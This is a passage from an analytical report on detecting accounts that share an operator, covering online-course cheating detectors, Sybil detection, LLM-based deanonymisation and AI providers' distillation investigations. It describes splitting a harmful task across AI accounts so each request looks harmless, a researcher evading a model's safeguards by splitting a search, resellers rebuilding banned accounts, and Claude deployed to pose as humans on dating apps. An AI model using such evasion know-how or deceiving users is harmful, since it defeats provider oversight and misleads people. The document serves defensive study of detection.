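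Evidence that the filters did not use is more valuable. In the Delft courses, about 20% of the flagged pairs had similar or identical registered names. One pair, which Bao's team picked at random, had the same full name, email addresses that shared eight consecutive characters, and the same IP address for every question. The harvester had answered every question in the course and got only 11.5% right. That pair is hard to explain innocently. A matching surname alone would be weaker evidence, since relatives who live together often share one. Bao's team did not report how often unflagged accounts at the same address had similar names, so the 20% is hard to interpret.

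Northcutt's team found similar signs, such as usernames that differed only in a final digit. In one course, they looked for written answers copied between users, and the filters had already flagged the accounts involved. The journal version, Northcutt, Ho and Chuang's *Detecting and preventing “multiple-account” cheating in massive open online courses* (2016), adds a small experiment to verify that people use CAMEO.

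A student in the physics course emailed the staff to complain that the correct answer to a question had changed within a week, and attached two screenshots. The question's numbers were randomised by account, and the screenshots showed two different versions. The student had apparently tried to submit one account's answer from the other. The detection method later flagged the student's account as a master without using the email.

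Such cases make it very likely that many flagged pairs of accounts each belonged to one person, but they don't prove that any particular pair did. Northcutt's team considered it unlikely but possible that a child could guess carelessly and click "show answer" while a parent submitted correct answers a few minutes later from another account. Two siblings could produce the same record if one looked up the answers and the other copied them. That would still be cheating, but a platform would be wrong to accuse either sibling of running both accounts.

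The filters can't easily distinguish these situations because most of them detect answers moving in one direction. Only the address relates directly to who is using an account, and people in the same home usually share it. Requiring that copying go only one way excludes study partners who help each other, but not pairs in which one person does all the helping.

### A detector without IP addresses

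IP addresses are an awkward basis for an accusation. A whole dormitory may share one, while a person who wants to hide can change theirs. Ruipérez-Valiente, Muñoz-Merino and colleagues (2018), in *Using Machine Learning to Detect ‘Multiple-Account’ Cheating*, therefore tried to recognise copied answers from behaviour alone. They used the same physics course and trained a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and combines their votes. Each tree sorts a submission through a series of tests, such as whether the learner took less than a certain time. Their forest had 500 trees and used 15 features:

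| What the features describe | Features |
|---|---|
| The student | Share of questions correct at the first attempt, time spent on videos, time spent on course pages, share of questions attempted, average number of attempts, average time needed for a correct answer |
| The problem | Type of assignment, type of response, when "show answer" is available, place in the course, whether the numbers are random, maximum number of attempts |
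| The submission | Time left before the deadline, time spent on the attempt, number of earlier attempts |

The features describing the student mattered most, especially the average time taken to answer correctly. This makes sense because a master account tends to answer quickly, be right on the first try and skip the videos.

The researchers trained the forest on 80% of the correct submissions and tested it on the other 20%, or 94,187 submissions. It flagged 96.6% of the copied submissions, about 5,260, and missed about 180. It also wrongly flagged 0.4% of the rest, about 345.

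These figures are impressive, but they measure agreement with the method in *Copying@Scale*, which supplied the labels. That method used IP addresses, so the researchers needed addresses to create the detector, even though it could run without them. If the six filters had wrongly labelled two siblings as one cheat, repeating the mistake would have raised the forest's score.

The test was also easier than it looks. The researchers divided the data by submission rather than by student, so the same person's answers could appear in both the training and test sets. All the copied submissions came from 149 accounts, and the six student features are the same for every submission a student makes. The forest could therefore score well by learning to recognise those 149 accounts, which would not help it with new students. A fairer test would use students left out of the training data, or another course.

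The researchers had also removed about 113,000 submissions from accounts that looked suspicious but had failed at least one of the six filters. When they later ran the forest on these, it flagged 11,157, or 9.9%. They concluded that most of the flagged submissions were probably copied, because the forest had such a high detection rate. But a detection rate is the share of copied answers that a detector finds, so it doesn't show how many flagged submissions were copied. The relevant figure is the 0.4% false-positive rate per submission. At that rate, only about 440 of the 113,000 would be false alarms, and the conclusion would stand. The rate could easily be much higher here, though, because these were the doubtful cases.

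Ruipérez-Valiente and colleagues suggested that a platform could warn a learner after three flagged submissions in a row, since this would rarely happen by chance. That reasoning assumes false alarms are independent, but a learner who already knows physics, answers quickly and ignores the videos looks suspicious on every question, so one false alarm makes the next more likely.

Even a perfect version of this detector would not link accounts, because it labels a submission as copied without identifying the account the answer came from. That may be enough for a course team, which mainly wants to know whether the learner earned the certificate honestly.

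Northcutt's 2017 thesis, *Classification with noisy labels*, took another approach to the five filters, which miss many cheats. It treated their verdicts as labels that are sometimes wrong. His technique, Rank Pruning, estimates how often the labels are wrong in each direction and trains a classifier that allows for the errors. It worked very well on pictures of handwritten digits, even with half of the positive labels wrong. However, the technique assumes that errors are random within each class, while the filters miss particular kinds of cheats, such as those who wait longer than five minutes. A classifier trained on the filters' verdicts may never learn to recognise those cheats.

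### One person or two partners?

Some of the same researchers later tried to detect collaboration between learners, and their results show how hard it can be to tell whether a pair of accounts belongs to one person or two. In *Towards a General Purpose Anomaly Detection Method to Identify Cheaters* (2019), Alexandron, Ruipérez-Valiente and Pritchard returned to the physics course with a program that looks for accounts that regularly submit work at nearly the same time. It identified 20 certificate earners as collaborators, but the six-filter method had already flagged 11 of them as people with several accounts.

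So for more than half of the supposed collaborators, one method indicated two people and the other indicated one. The researchers counted all 11 as multiple-account cheats because that pattern was more specific. This was a reasonable way to keep the categories separate, but it added no evidence about how many people there were.

They then trained a detector on the multiple-account cheats and tested it on the nine remaining collaborators. It used odd behaviour, such as getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong, or answering many questions in under 30 seconds. On average, it flagged 72% of the collaborators. This was encouraging for the researchers, who wanted a detector that would work for several kinds of cheating. But it also suggests that a person who copies from a friend behaves much like one who copies from a second account, which would make it harder to link accounts by behaviour.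 The detector also flagged 16% of the learners whom neither method had accused. That is nearly 70 of more than 400 people, compared with six or seven collaborators.

Ruipérez-Valiente, Jaramillo-Morillo and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven detection and characterization of communities of accounts collaborating in MOOCs*, tried to sort such pairs by what each account did in the rest of the course. They used two Coursera courses, one on philosophy and one on music theory, and kept only the accounts that had submitted every quiz. They linked accounts whose quiz submissions were less than 30 minutes apart on average. This produced 41 pairs and a few larger groups, 125 accounts in all.

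The researchers used a clustering program, which groups similar cases without predefined categories, to divide the accounts into three types based on their grades, numbers of submissions, active days and videos watched. The first type had high grades and watched most of the videos. The second also had high grades but watched few videos. The third had low grades and few active days but many submissions, and the researchers suspected these accounts were harvesters.

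The researchers interpreted each pair by the types of account in it. Eight of the 41 pairs consisted of two hard-working accounts, which the researchers called fruitful collaboration. In one, the partners submitted their quizzes less than three minutes apart on average, took turns submitting first, and both scored 100. In twelve pairs, one account was hard-working and the other earned a high grade with little effort, which looked like free-riding. In six pairs, both accounts earned high grades with little effort, and the researchers suspected illicit collaboration. Seven pairs consisted of a hard-working account and a suspected harvester.

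This is better evidence than timing alone because it reflects whether each account seems to have its own purpose. An account that watches 35 videos over 26 days probably belongs to someone who wants to learn. A lack of such activity is much harder to interpret. A struggling student who guesses repeatedly while sitting beside a more capable friend, watches no videos and fails the course would look very much like a harvester. Ruipérez-Valiente and colleagues had no confirmed cases to check their labels against, and they presented them as hypotheses.

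## Which parts of the online-course method carry over to AI accounts?

Northcutt and colleagues could see both halves of CAMEO because both happen on the course platform. An attacker who splits a task between AI accounts combines the answers elsewhere, so most of what the CAMEO filters measure is missing, as in the example of the hobbyist with three accounts.

### A transfer with only one end on record

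Unlike two accounts on the same course, the hobbyist's accounts may have no questions in common, since each asks about a different part of the robot. The first CAMEO filter then has no gaps to count. To pass, a pair needs a 90% probability that more than nine-tenths of its gaps are positive. With no data, the filter's formula gives 20%, so the pair fails.

A provider could count related questions instead of identical ones, but it would first have to work out which questions belong to the same project, which is much of what it is trying to find out.

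In CAMEO, answers also pass in a known direction, from the harvester account to the master account. In the robot project, all three accounts collect answers and none receives them from another. Some projects do impose an order on the questions. For example, the hobbyist may need to know how much power the motor uses before asking which battery to choose. But two strangers who each asked one of these questions would have an even chance of asking them in that order.

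The most important part that does not carry over is the time gap between viewing an answer and submitting it. An AI provider records when it sent the hobbyist an answer, but not when the hobbyist uses it, perhaps by adding it to a design on their own computer. Without that second time, the provider cannot calculate the gap, even with a better algorithm.

### Answers that come back as questions

The gap returns if one account's output reappears in another account's input. Suppose the hobbyist's motor account receives a table of torques, and the hobbyist pastes that table into the battery account to ask how large the battery should be. The provider then knows when the first account received the table, when the second account submitted it, and which way the text went.

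How much this proves depends on the text. A model may give thousands of people almost the same explanation of how a motor works, and some of them will publish it where strangers can copy it. A long passage full of unusual figures is much less likely to match by coincidence.

Even a perfect match shows only that the text got from one account to the other, and one member of a robotics club could have emailed it to another. A match is therefore better evidence of an access coalition than of a single operator. The provider can find a match only if it has kept the first answer, and the match is harder to recognise if someone has summarised or edited the text in between.

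### Certificates, addresses and speed

In an online course, the certificate shows which account benefits, but AI accounts don't earn one. Each of the hobbyist's accounts gets a useful answer, and the robot exists only in the hobbyist's workshop.

The shared address carries over better, since an AI provider can also see where requests come from. But a shared address is weaker evidence of a single person when software sends the requests. If a homework app forwards its pupils' questions from one server, every pupil has the same address. Even on Facebook, *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) found a few addresses that more than 100,000 people used in a day. An AI provider that copied the CAMEO limit on accounts per address would protect the customers of popular applications, but would also miss any attacker among them.

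Speed is much weaker grounds for suspicion with AI accounts than with online learners. A learner who solves a physics problem in a few seconds is suspicious, but AI companies sell API access so that programs can send requests quickly. Fast replies are also normal on Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents can post. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that half of the Moltbook posts that received a comment had one within 16 seconds.

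Three signals carry over to AI accounts: the order and timing of each account's activity, the infrastructure that accounts share, and any recurring pattern in their requests. Two accounts can match on these without asking the same question.

However, an account shows a pattern only if it acts repeatedly. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, added fake reviews to real Amazon data and scored each account by how often it had reviewed products while their ratings looked distorted. When they assigned the same fake reviews to fewer accounts, so that each account wrote more of them, the chance that a fake account scored higher than an ordinary one rose from 50%, no better than a coin toss, to about 80%. An AI service has no public rating to distort, so a provider can't copy the score. But the same limit applies,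 because an account that has asked only one question has no habits to compare.

### Accounts that act in step

Facebook and Instagram used SynchroTrap, a system built by Cao's team, on a very large scale to find accounts that repeatedly did the same thing at about the same time.

For each action, SynchroTrap takes the account, the time and one other detail, such as the network address or the page that the account "liked". Two actions match if that detail is the same and they happen close together, for example within an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the share of their actions that match, a measure known as Jaccard similarity:

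similarity = m / (a + b − m)

m is the number of matches, and a and b are the two accounts' total numbers of actions. SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts above a chosen threshold and treats each connected group as a possible campaign.

In August 2013 it found more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's other defences had missed about 1.9 million of these accounts. The company's security staff inspected random samples and judged over 99% of the accounts to be malicious.

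Two things made this easier than finding a split AI task. First, the campaigns were large. Cao and colleagues discarded small groups, because Facebook's staff had found that nearly all the accounts were malicious only in groups of more than 200. That rule would also discard the distributed attacks that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested, which used at most twenty agents, and the hobbyist's three accounts.

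Second, many of the campaigns had a visible target, such as an Instagram user who wanted more followers, while the hobbyist's accounts have no target on the AI service. The results are more encouraging here, because SynchroTrap also found 321 campaigns from logins, using only the IP address and the time. The inspectors found no innocent accounts in their sample of these.

Some of the accounts belonged to people other than the attackers. Among the accounts that Facebook's staff reviewed for one type of campaign, attackers had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by tricking their owners. A correct link between two accounts may therefore lead to two innocent owners as well as the attacker who controls both accounts.

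### Two accounts with almost the same timetable

Even very close timing can prove little. In an invented example, a provider divides five working days into 720 ten-minute windows. Accounts A and B are each active in 20 windows, and 19 of these are the same for both. Their similarity is 19 / (20 + 20 − 19), or about 0.90.

If each account had chosen its windows at random, they would share about half a window on average (20 × 20 / 720). Chance therefore cannot explain the nineteen they share, but a single operator is not the only other explanation.

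| Who has the accounts | Why the times match | What else the provider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| One hobbyist | The hobbyist keeps two browser windows open and asks about motors in one and batteries in the other | Both accounts change their routine together, and few other accounts follow it |
| Two shops that use the same application | The application rewrites both shops' product descriptions whenever a wholesaler updates its catalogue | Many other accounts are active at the same times and send similarly worded requests |
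| Two firms with scheduled jobs | Each firm summarises its sales figures at 9:00, 12:00, 15:00 and 18:00, and one job ran late once | The times are round numbers, and one job can fail without affecting the other |

The calculation is wrong because people and programs don't act at random times. A fairer test would compare A and B with other pairs of accounts that the provider knows are unrelated, preferably pairs that use the same application. If many of those pairs also reach 0.90, the timing is very weak evidence that A and B share an operator.

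An extra signal helps only if it has a different cause from the first. The two shops may share an address as well as a timetable, because the application sends both shops' requests from its own server. A provider that counted the address and the timing as separate clues would become more confident without learning anything new. A shared application also doesn't rule out a single operator, since one firm could own both scheduled jobs.

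Zhang and colleagues applied this measure, with the same ten-minute windows, to nine days of activity by real agents on Moltbook in early 2026. The two agents with the most similar timing were both active in 61 of 64 windows, a similarity of 0.95, and 160 pairs scored above 0.5. The researchers also looked for identical posts under different names, names that differed only in a number, and agents that replied to their own posts. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one of the four signals.

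The signals Zhang's team used are too weak to support its conclusion that nearly one in seven agents belonged to a coordinated campaign. Only twenty agents showed three or more signals. One signal was an agent replying to itself, which 1,183 agents did, but this requires only one account. The most widely copied post, which appeared 2,411 times under 136 names, was a short command for creating units of a digital token, and people who had never met could have told their agents to post it. Names that form a numbered series are better evidence, especially one series with 141 members.

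The researchers did not know who owned any of the agents, so they could not check how often a signal was right. The 13.7% is the share of agents worth investigating. The share that had the same operator as another agent could be much lower, or it could be higher if some operators left none of these signals.

### Accounts that behave alike

Two accounts can also behave alike even if they are active on different days. *You Are How You Click* (Wang, Konolige and colleagues, 2013) used this idea to detect fake accounts on social networks. The fuller journal version, *Clickstream User Behavior Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), describes tests on 5,998 real users and 9,994 banned fake accounts from Renren, a Chinese site similar to Facebook.

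The researchers sorted the clicks in each account's clickstream into eight categories, such as viewing photos and making friend requests, and the pauses between clicks into five ranges. They then counted how often each short sequence of clicks and pauses occurred. A clustering program used these counts to divide the accounts into about 100 groups of similar accounts. The researchers classed any group that contained a known real user as normal and the rest as fake.

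The method wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of real users and missed fewer than 4% of fake accounts. Fake accounts spent 41% of their clicks on friend requests, while real users spent 76% of theirs looking at photos. Timing alone did much worse, because some fake accounts clicked about as fast as people do. Using only the order of clicks worked almost as well as using the order and the pauses together.

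Renren and LinkedIn also tried the program on new data. At Renren it flagged about 22,000 of a million users and found a group that hid advertisements inside pictures, which the site's text filters couldn't read. Neither company released error rates.

Grouping accounts by behaviour is a good way to find ones that act like known kinds of fake accounts, but it doesn't show who controls them. In one run on the full data, the program produced 60 normal groups from about 6,000 real people whom Renren had picked at random. An average group held about a hundred strangers with similar habits, so being in the same group is very weak evidence that accounts share an operator.

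*Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (Bartnicki and Chudziak, 2026) came closer to comparing individual accounts. Ethereum is a public ledger where people hold digital money in accounts called wallets. New projects sometimes give free tokens to early users, and one person can claim several shares by using many wallets.

The researchers turned each wallet's history into a string of symbols that recorded the pauses between transactions, the steps each transaction involved and the function it called. They compared the strings with gzip, a common program for making files smaller. Gzip saves space by replacing repeated passages with short references, so two similar histories take up less room when it compresses them together. The distance between histories x and y is:

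distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

C is the size after compression, and xy is one history followed by the other. Suppose each history compresses to 1,000 bytes. If the two together compress to 1,200 bytes, the distance is 0.2 and they have a lot in common. At 1,950 bytes, the distance is 0.95 and they share almost nothing.

Each test used 900 wallets, with equal numbers of Sybil wallets, ordinary users' wallets and automated trading wallets. On average, 75% of the ten wallets closest to a Sybil wallet were also Sybil wallets, compared with the 33% expected by chance. With timing alone, the figure was 56%. The method was less accurate when it matched a wallet's later activity to other wallets' earlier activity.

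Bartnicki and Chudziak also report that 92% of Sybil wallets had at least one other Sybil wallet among their ten closest. This is less useful than the 75% result, because ten wallets drawn at random would include at least one Sybil wallet about 98% of the time.

The test doesn't measure whether two wallets share an operator, because its labels only identified which wallets were Sybil wallets. If two rival operators used similar scripts, the test would count a match between their wallets as a success. An AI provider could compress its request logs in the same way, but it would need examples of accounts with a confirmed common operator to find out whether matching accounts tend to share one.

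### Recognising the writer

Unlike a wallet, an AI account often contains a lot of its user's own writing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could match writing by the same person. The researchers divided each of 5,000 Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later profile, with a one-year gap between them. They then tried to find each user's other profile among 10,000 candidates, half of which belonged to people outside the original 5,000.

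A language model first summarised each profile, noting interests, personal details and writing style. Another model turned the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers used cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two such lists, to find the 15 most similar candidates, and a language model chose among them. Finally, a model compared the proposed matches with one another and ranked them from most to least convincing. At a setting where 99% of the proposed matches were right, the method found about a third of the users. An older method, which compared only the forums people had posted in, found almost none, even when the researchers allowed one match in ten to be wrong.

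This test is closer to account linkage than the studies of fake accounts are, because each correct match joined two profiles of one person. But it was easier than the real task, because every user in the search had a second profile to find, while most people on an AI service probably don't have a secret second account. The profiles could also contain hundreds of comments on anything the person cared about.

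The method did much worse with narrower material. When Lermen and colleagues used only people's opinions of films, and required 90% of the matches to be right, they identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. The hobbyist's separate questions about batteries and motors would probably be closer to the one-film case.

People do reveal who they are when they talk to an AI system, though. Anthropic published partly redacted interviews in which an AI interviewer asked 125 scientists about their work. Lermen's team gave 33 of the interviews to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Earlier, a researcher named Li had identified six of 24 scientists by splitting the search into harmless-looking tasks to get past a model's safeguards. In both cases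 the clues came mainly from what the scientists said about their research, not from how they wrote.

Newer models can sometimes name a writer without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who had written it. The models had no list of candidates or similarity score, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

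A provider could link two accounts if a model recognised the same person in both, but this depends on how much that person has published. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing. An operator who has written little online would remain unknown, however distinctive their style.

### When software does the typing

All of these methods become harder to use when a program writes the requests. In the distributed attacks that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested, an open-weight model wrote the instructions for the other agents. Those instructions are in the model's style, and anyone can download the model.

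A provider could probably tell that a machine had written the requests. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged about one human text in 10,000. Two of the models they tested named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of texts from other companies' models. The texts were stories, reviews and articles, and short technical requests may be harder to classify. Even correctly identifying the model would not reveal who was running it.

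The order of actions has the same problem. Two strangers who use the same programming agent may both produce a long series of requests in which the agent reads files, edits them and runs tests, simply because the software works that way. The habits that might distinguish the two people, such as their spelling or how long they take to read an answer, largely disappear from the record. A linkage method could therefore wrongly link more strangers and miss more accounts that share an operator.

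AI accounts can still follow a human daily schedule. Activity on Moltbook rose and fell with the time of day and peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. Zhang and colleagues took this as indirect evidence that people were directing most of the agents as they worked. But millions of people keep those hours, so the schedule alone can't show that several accounts have the same operator.

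A program can also create its own pattern. The Sybil wallets on Ethereum resembled one another more than ordinary users' wallets did, probably because their operators ran the same scripts on many wallets. A script's repeated sequences could link accounts better than any human habit if only one operator uses it, but they are almost useless for showing who is behind a particular pair if thousands of customers use it. A provider would have to find out how many unrelated accounts run the same program before treating such a resemblance as a link.

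## How have AI providers linked accounts in practice?

AI providers link accounts, sometimes thousands at once. The most detailed public cases come from Anthropic, which has accused Chinese AI laboratories of distilling its Claude models. Distillation is a common training method, and Anthropic uses it on its own models. But the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it alleges that the laboratories used fraudulent accounts to gain access and copy what Claude can do.

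### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three laboratories used about 24,000 accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It thought this looked like load balancing, in which software spreads work across many accounts to get more done. This evidence suggested coordination but didn't identify the operator. Anthropic identified DeepSeek by tracing request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, to particular researchers at the laboratory.

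Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used hundreds of accounts of several types. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic combined metadata with signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the campaign's timing against the company's public product plans. In some cases, other AI companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

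A detail that points to a named researcher is much better evidence than similar behaviour, because if two accounts lead to the same person, the provider doesn't have to estimate how often two strangers would behave alike. But providers can use this evidence only when people leave such details behind, and Anthropic does not disclose which details it found. It cited metadata in all three cases, so none of them shows that behaviour alone would have been enough to link the accounts.

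A simultaneous change across many accounts can still suggest a single operator. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. But many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day, so the shift is weak evidence without a comparison with their accounts, which Anthropic did not publish.

### Alibaba's accounts

In a June letter to two US senators, seen by Reuters, Anthropic made a larger accusation. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

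In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the figure at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges counted earlier fell within those three months, the earlier count left out at least 122 million. Either the campaign continued on a huge scale after the period covered by the letter, or the June count missed most of it. The first seems likelier. Anthropic knew who was responsible, but says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

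Alibaba's software also added the same instruction to every request, asking Claude to write out its reasoning. Anthropic does not say whether it used this instruction to link the accounts, but it would be a good clue because thousands of unrelated users are unlikely to add the same unusual instruction unless they use the same software.

### Fewer than six requests a day

In September, Anthropic accused seven laboratories: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) put the total at roughly 190 million exchanges. Dividing the exchanges by the number of accounts shows that some accounts sent requests quite slowly, rather than at the inhuman rate such a large total suggests.

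| Laboratory and period | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Under 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, 45 days (June letter) | Almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 26 |
| Zhipu, 10 days (cleaning Claude's reasoning only) | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |

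Zhipu's row includes only the exchanges in which the company cleaned up Claude's recorded reasoning for use as training data, and the average there is calculated as if all of them went through Zhipu's 273 accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over the same ten days. If those all went through the same accounts, the average was roughly 1,100 per account per day. Any of the averages could also hide a few very busy accounts. Even so, many programmers send more than six requests a day, so a limit on each account's volume would probably have missed most of Moonshot's accounts, and the campaign was conspicuous only when someone looked at them together.

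The content of the requests would not have helped much either. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot was forwarding questions to Claude from customers of its own chatbot, Kimi, and showing them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. A program that compared writing styles would have found the many customers who wrote the questions, but not that Moonshot was sending them.

### How sure, how soon, and who can check

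Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular laboratories with "high confidence", but does not give a probability. The phrase applies to each campaign as a whole, not to each account, so Anthropic could be right that Alibaba ran a campaign and still have included hundreds of unrelated accounts in its count.

It is also unclear how long detection took. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, but did not publish when the requests began or when it first became suspicious. The letter about Alibaba is dated 10 June, so Anthropic must have noticed within seven weeks of the earliest exchanges it counted. That may be soon enough to disrupt a campaign that needs months of data, but an attacker who needs only a few answers would have finished long before then.

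Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic has not published the network addresses, payment records or metadata behind its distillation cases. It also did not publish the dates of MiniMax's requests, so nobody else can repeat its comparison of that traffic with MiniMax's product plans.

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September accusations and DeepSeek did not reply, according to the Taiwanese news article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, responded to an earlier White House accusation that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model. He joked that Moonshot must have trained K3 in 15 days, the time between the two models' public releases. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026)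 also quoted researchers who complained that US officials had offered no proof.

Others object to the accusation on principle. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that distillation is widespread and that Anthropic wants to hold back China's AI industry (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). His criticism of Anthropic's motives may be fair, but it doesn't address whether the accounts had a common operator.

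Anthropic has something to gain from its accusations. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports that, in the June letter, Anthropic asked Congress for tighter limits on chip exports and penalties for companies that run distillation campaigns. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the accusations false, but it is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

On 8 September, a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Five of the six also appear on Anthropic's list. This overlap is weaker evidence than agreement between independent lists would be, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and both lists may depend partly on the same records.

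A Chinese investigation could better test Anthropic's account. China's internet regulator summoned all seven companies and is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot let users' data reach Anthropic, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* and Stan. The regulator has no obvious reason to help an American company, so a finding that the data reached Anthropic would strongly support Anthropic's account. The investigation was still open as of 22 September.

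### One reseller, many customers

In most of these cases, the laboratories reached Claude through proxy services, which are businesses that control many accounts and sell access to people who can't or don't want to open their own. The service is then the operator of the accounts, and the laboratory is one of its customers.

Suppose the robot hobbyist from earlier buys access from such a reseller. The reseller might send the battery question through one account and the motor question through another. A provider that links all the reseller's accounts has correctly found one operator and has both questions in one place. But they are mixed with other customers' questions, so the provider still has to find out which ones came from the same customer.

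Anthropic described one proxy network that controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. This makes Anthropic's February total of 24,000 accounts harder to interpret. If the total included that network, as seems likely, most of the accounts belonged to a network that also served people unconnected to the three laboratories.

Similarly, some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assumed that each cluster of accounts had a single customer would have attributed these competitors' requests to Alibaba.

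A single account may have many users. Anthropic investigated one that had been used to help write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Login records linked it to proxies that a group of already banned accounts had also used. A reseller was using the account to relay messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had produced the whole grant application in about an hour.

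The cases differ in who controls the accounts and who ends up with the answers:

| Case | Who controls the accounts | Who gets the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Network of more than 20,000 accounts | A proxy service | Distillers and unrelated customers |
| Relay used for the orthopoxvirus application | A reseller | More than a dozen separate customers |
| MiniMax's proxy service | A shell company that Anthropic connects to MiniMax | The service's customers and, Anthropic believes, MiniMax |
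| SenseTime's purchased transcripts | Apps and routing services used by other people | Those people first, and SenseTime later |
| A stolen API key | The company that owns the account, until a thief obtains its key | The company and the thief |

The SenseTime case is the hardest of these for account linkage to detect. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, so it didn't need to control the accounts that collected them. The purchase brought those conversations together only after Claude had answered, so even knowing who operated every account would not have revealed the connection at the time.

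A provider could correctly link a stolen key to attacks and then ban the company it was stolen from. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with the ShinyHunters extortion group used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Mass bans can also affect people who only bought access from a reseller. Buying it may have broken the provider's rules, but it doesn't mean they took part in distillation. When Anthropic checked 30 days of use connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

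### Would these methods catch a split task?

Distillation gives a provider far more evidence for linking accounts than a split task does. The average account in the February campaigns had nearly 700 exchanges with Claude, while each of the hobbyist's three accounts might have only one. Distillers also repeat prompts that might look innocent individually. Anthropic describes tens of thousands of variations of one prompt arriving from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A split task needs different questions, and the attacker can stop once each has a good answer.

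The public cases also don't show how often linkage succeeds. Providers can only report the campaigns they detect, and Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable or new rather than typical. The seven laboratories caught could be most of the total or a small fraction of it. No provider publishes how many accounts it linked wrongly, so the rate of false accusations is also unknown.

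Other providers have published less about linking accounts. According to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI warned US lawmakers in February that DeepSeek was trying to copy its models. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, according to Lawfare, a publication about law and national security. Those queries could have come from one account or from thousands.

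Two of Anthropic's other cases are closer to a split task, because no single exchange revealed the whole scheme. In the first, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, while the apps told customers that everyone was human. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the deception nor how the studio made money from it. Anthropic banned a large group of accounts, along with those of the studio's employees. It also published the names of the apps, several web domains and a network address that carried the traffic. Outsiders can therefore check that the apps and domains exist, but not that the banned accounts belonged to the studio. The volume was still large, at about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

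The second case involved fewer people and more varied work. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. The request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform from new consumer accounts under different identities. Anthropic also recognised this, but does not say when.

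Of these cases, this one comes closest to what a provider would have to do to catch a split task. Anthropic does not explain how it recognised the operator the second time. It may have helped that the operator was still using Claude to write code for the same platform, which would be much more distinctive than a few questions about batteries and motors. The investigation began only because one request looked dangerous enough to block. If an attacker divides a task well, every request looks harmless, so investigators have no such request to start from.

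## Can related requests be grouped without knowing who sent them?

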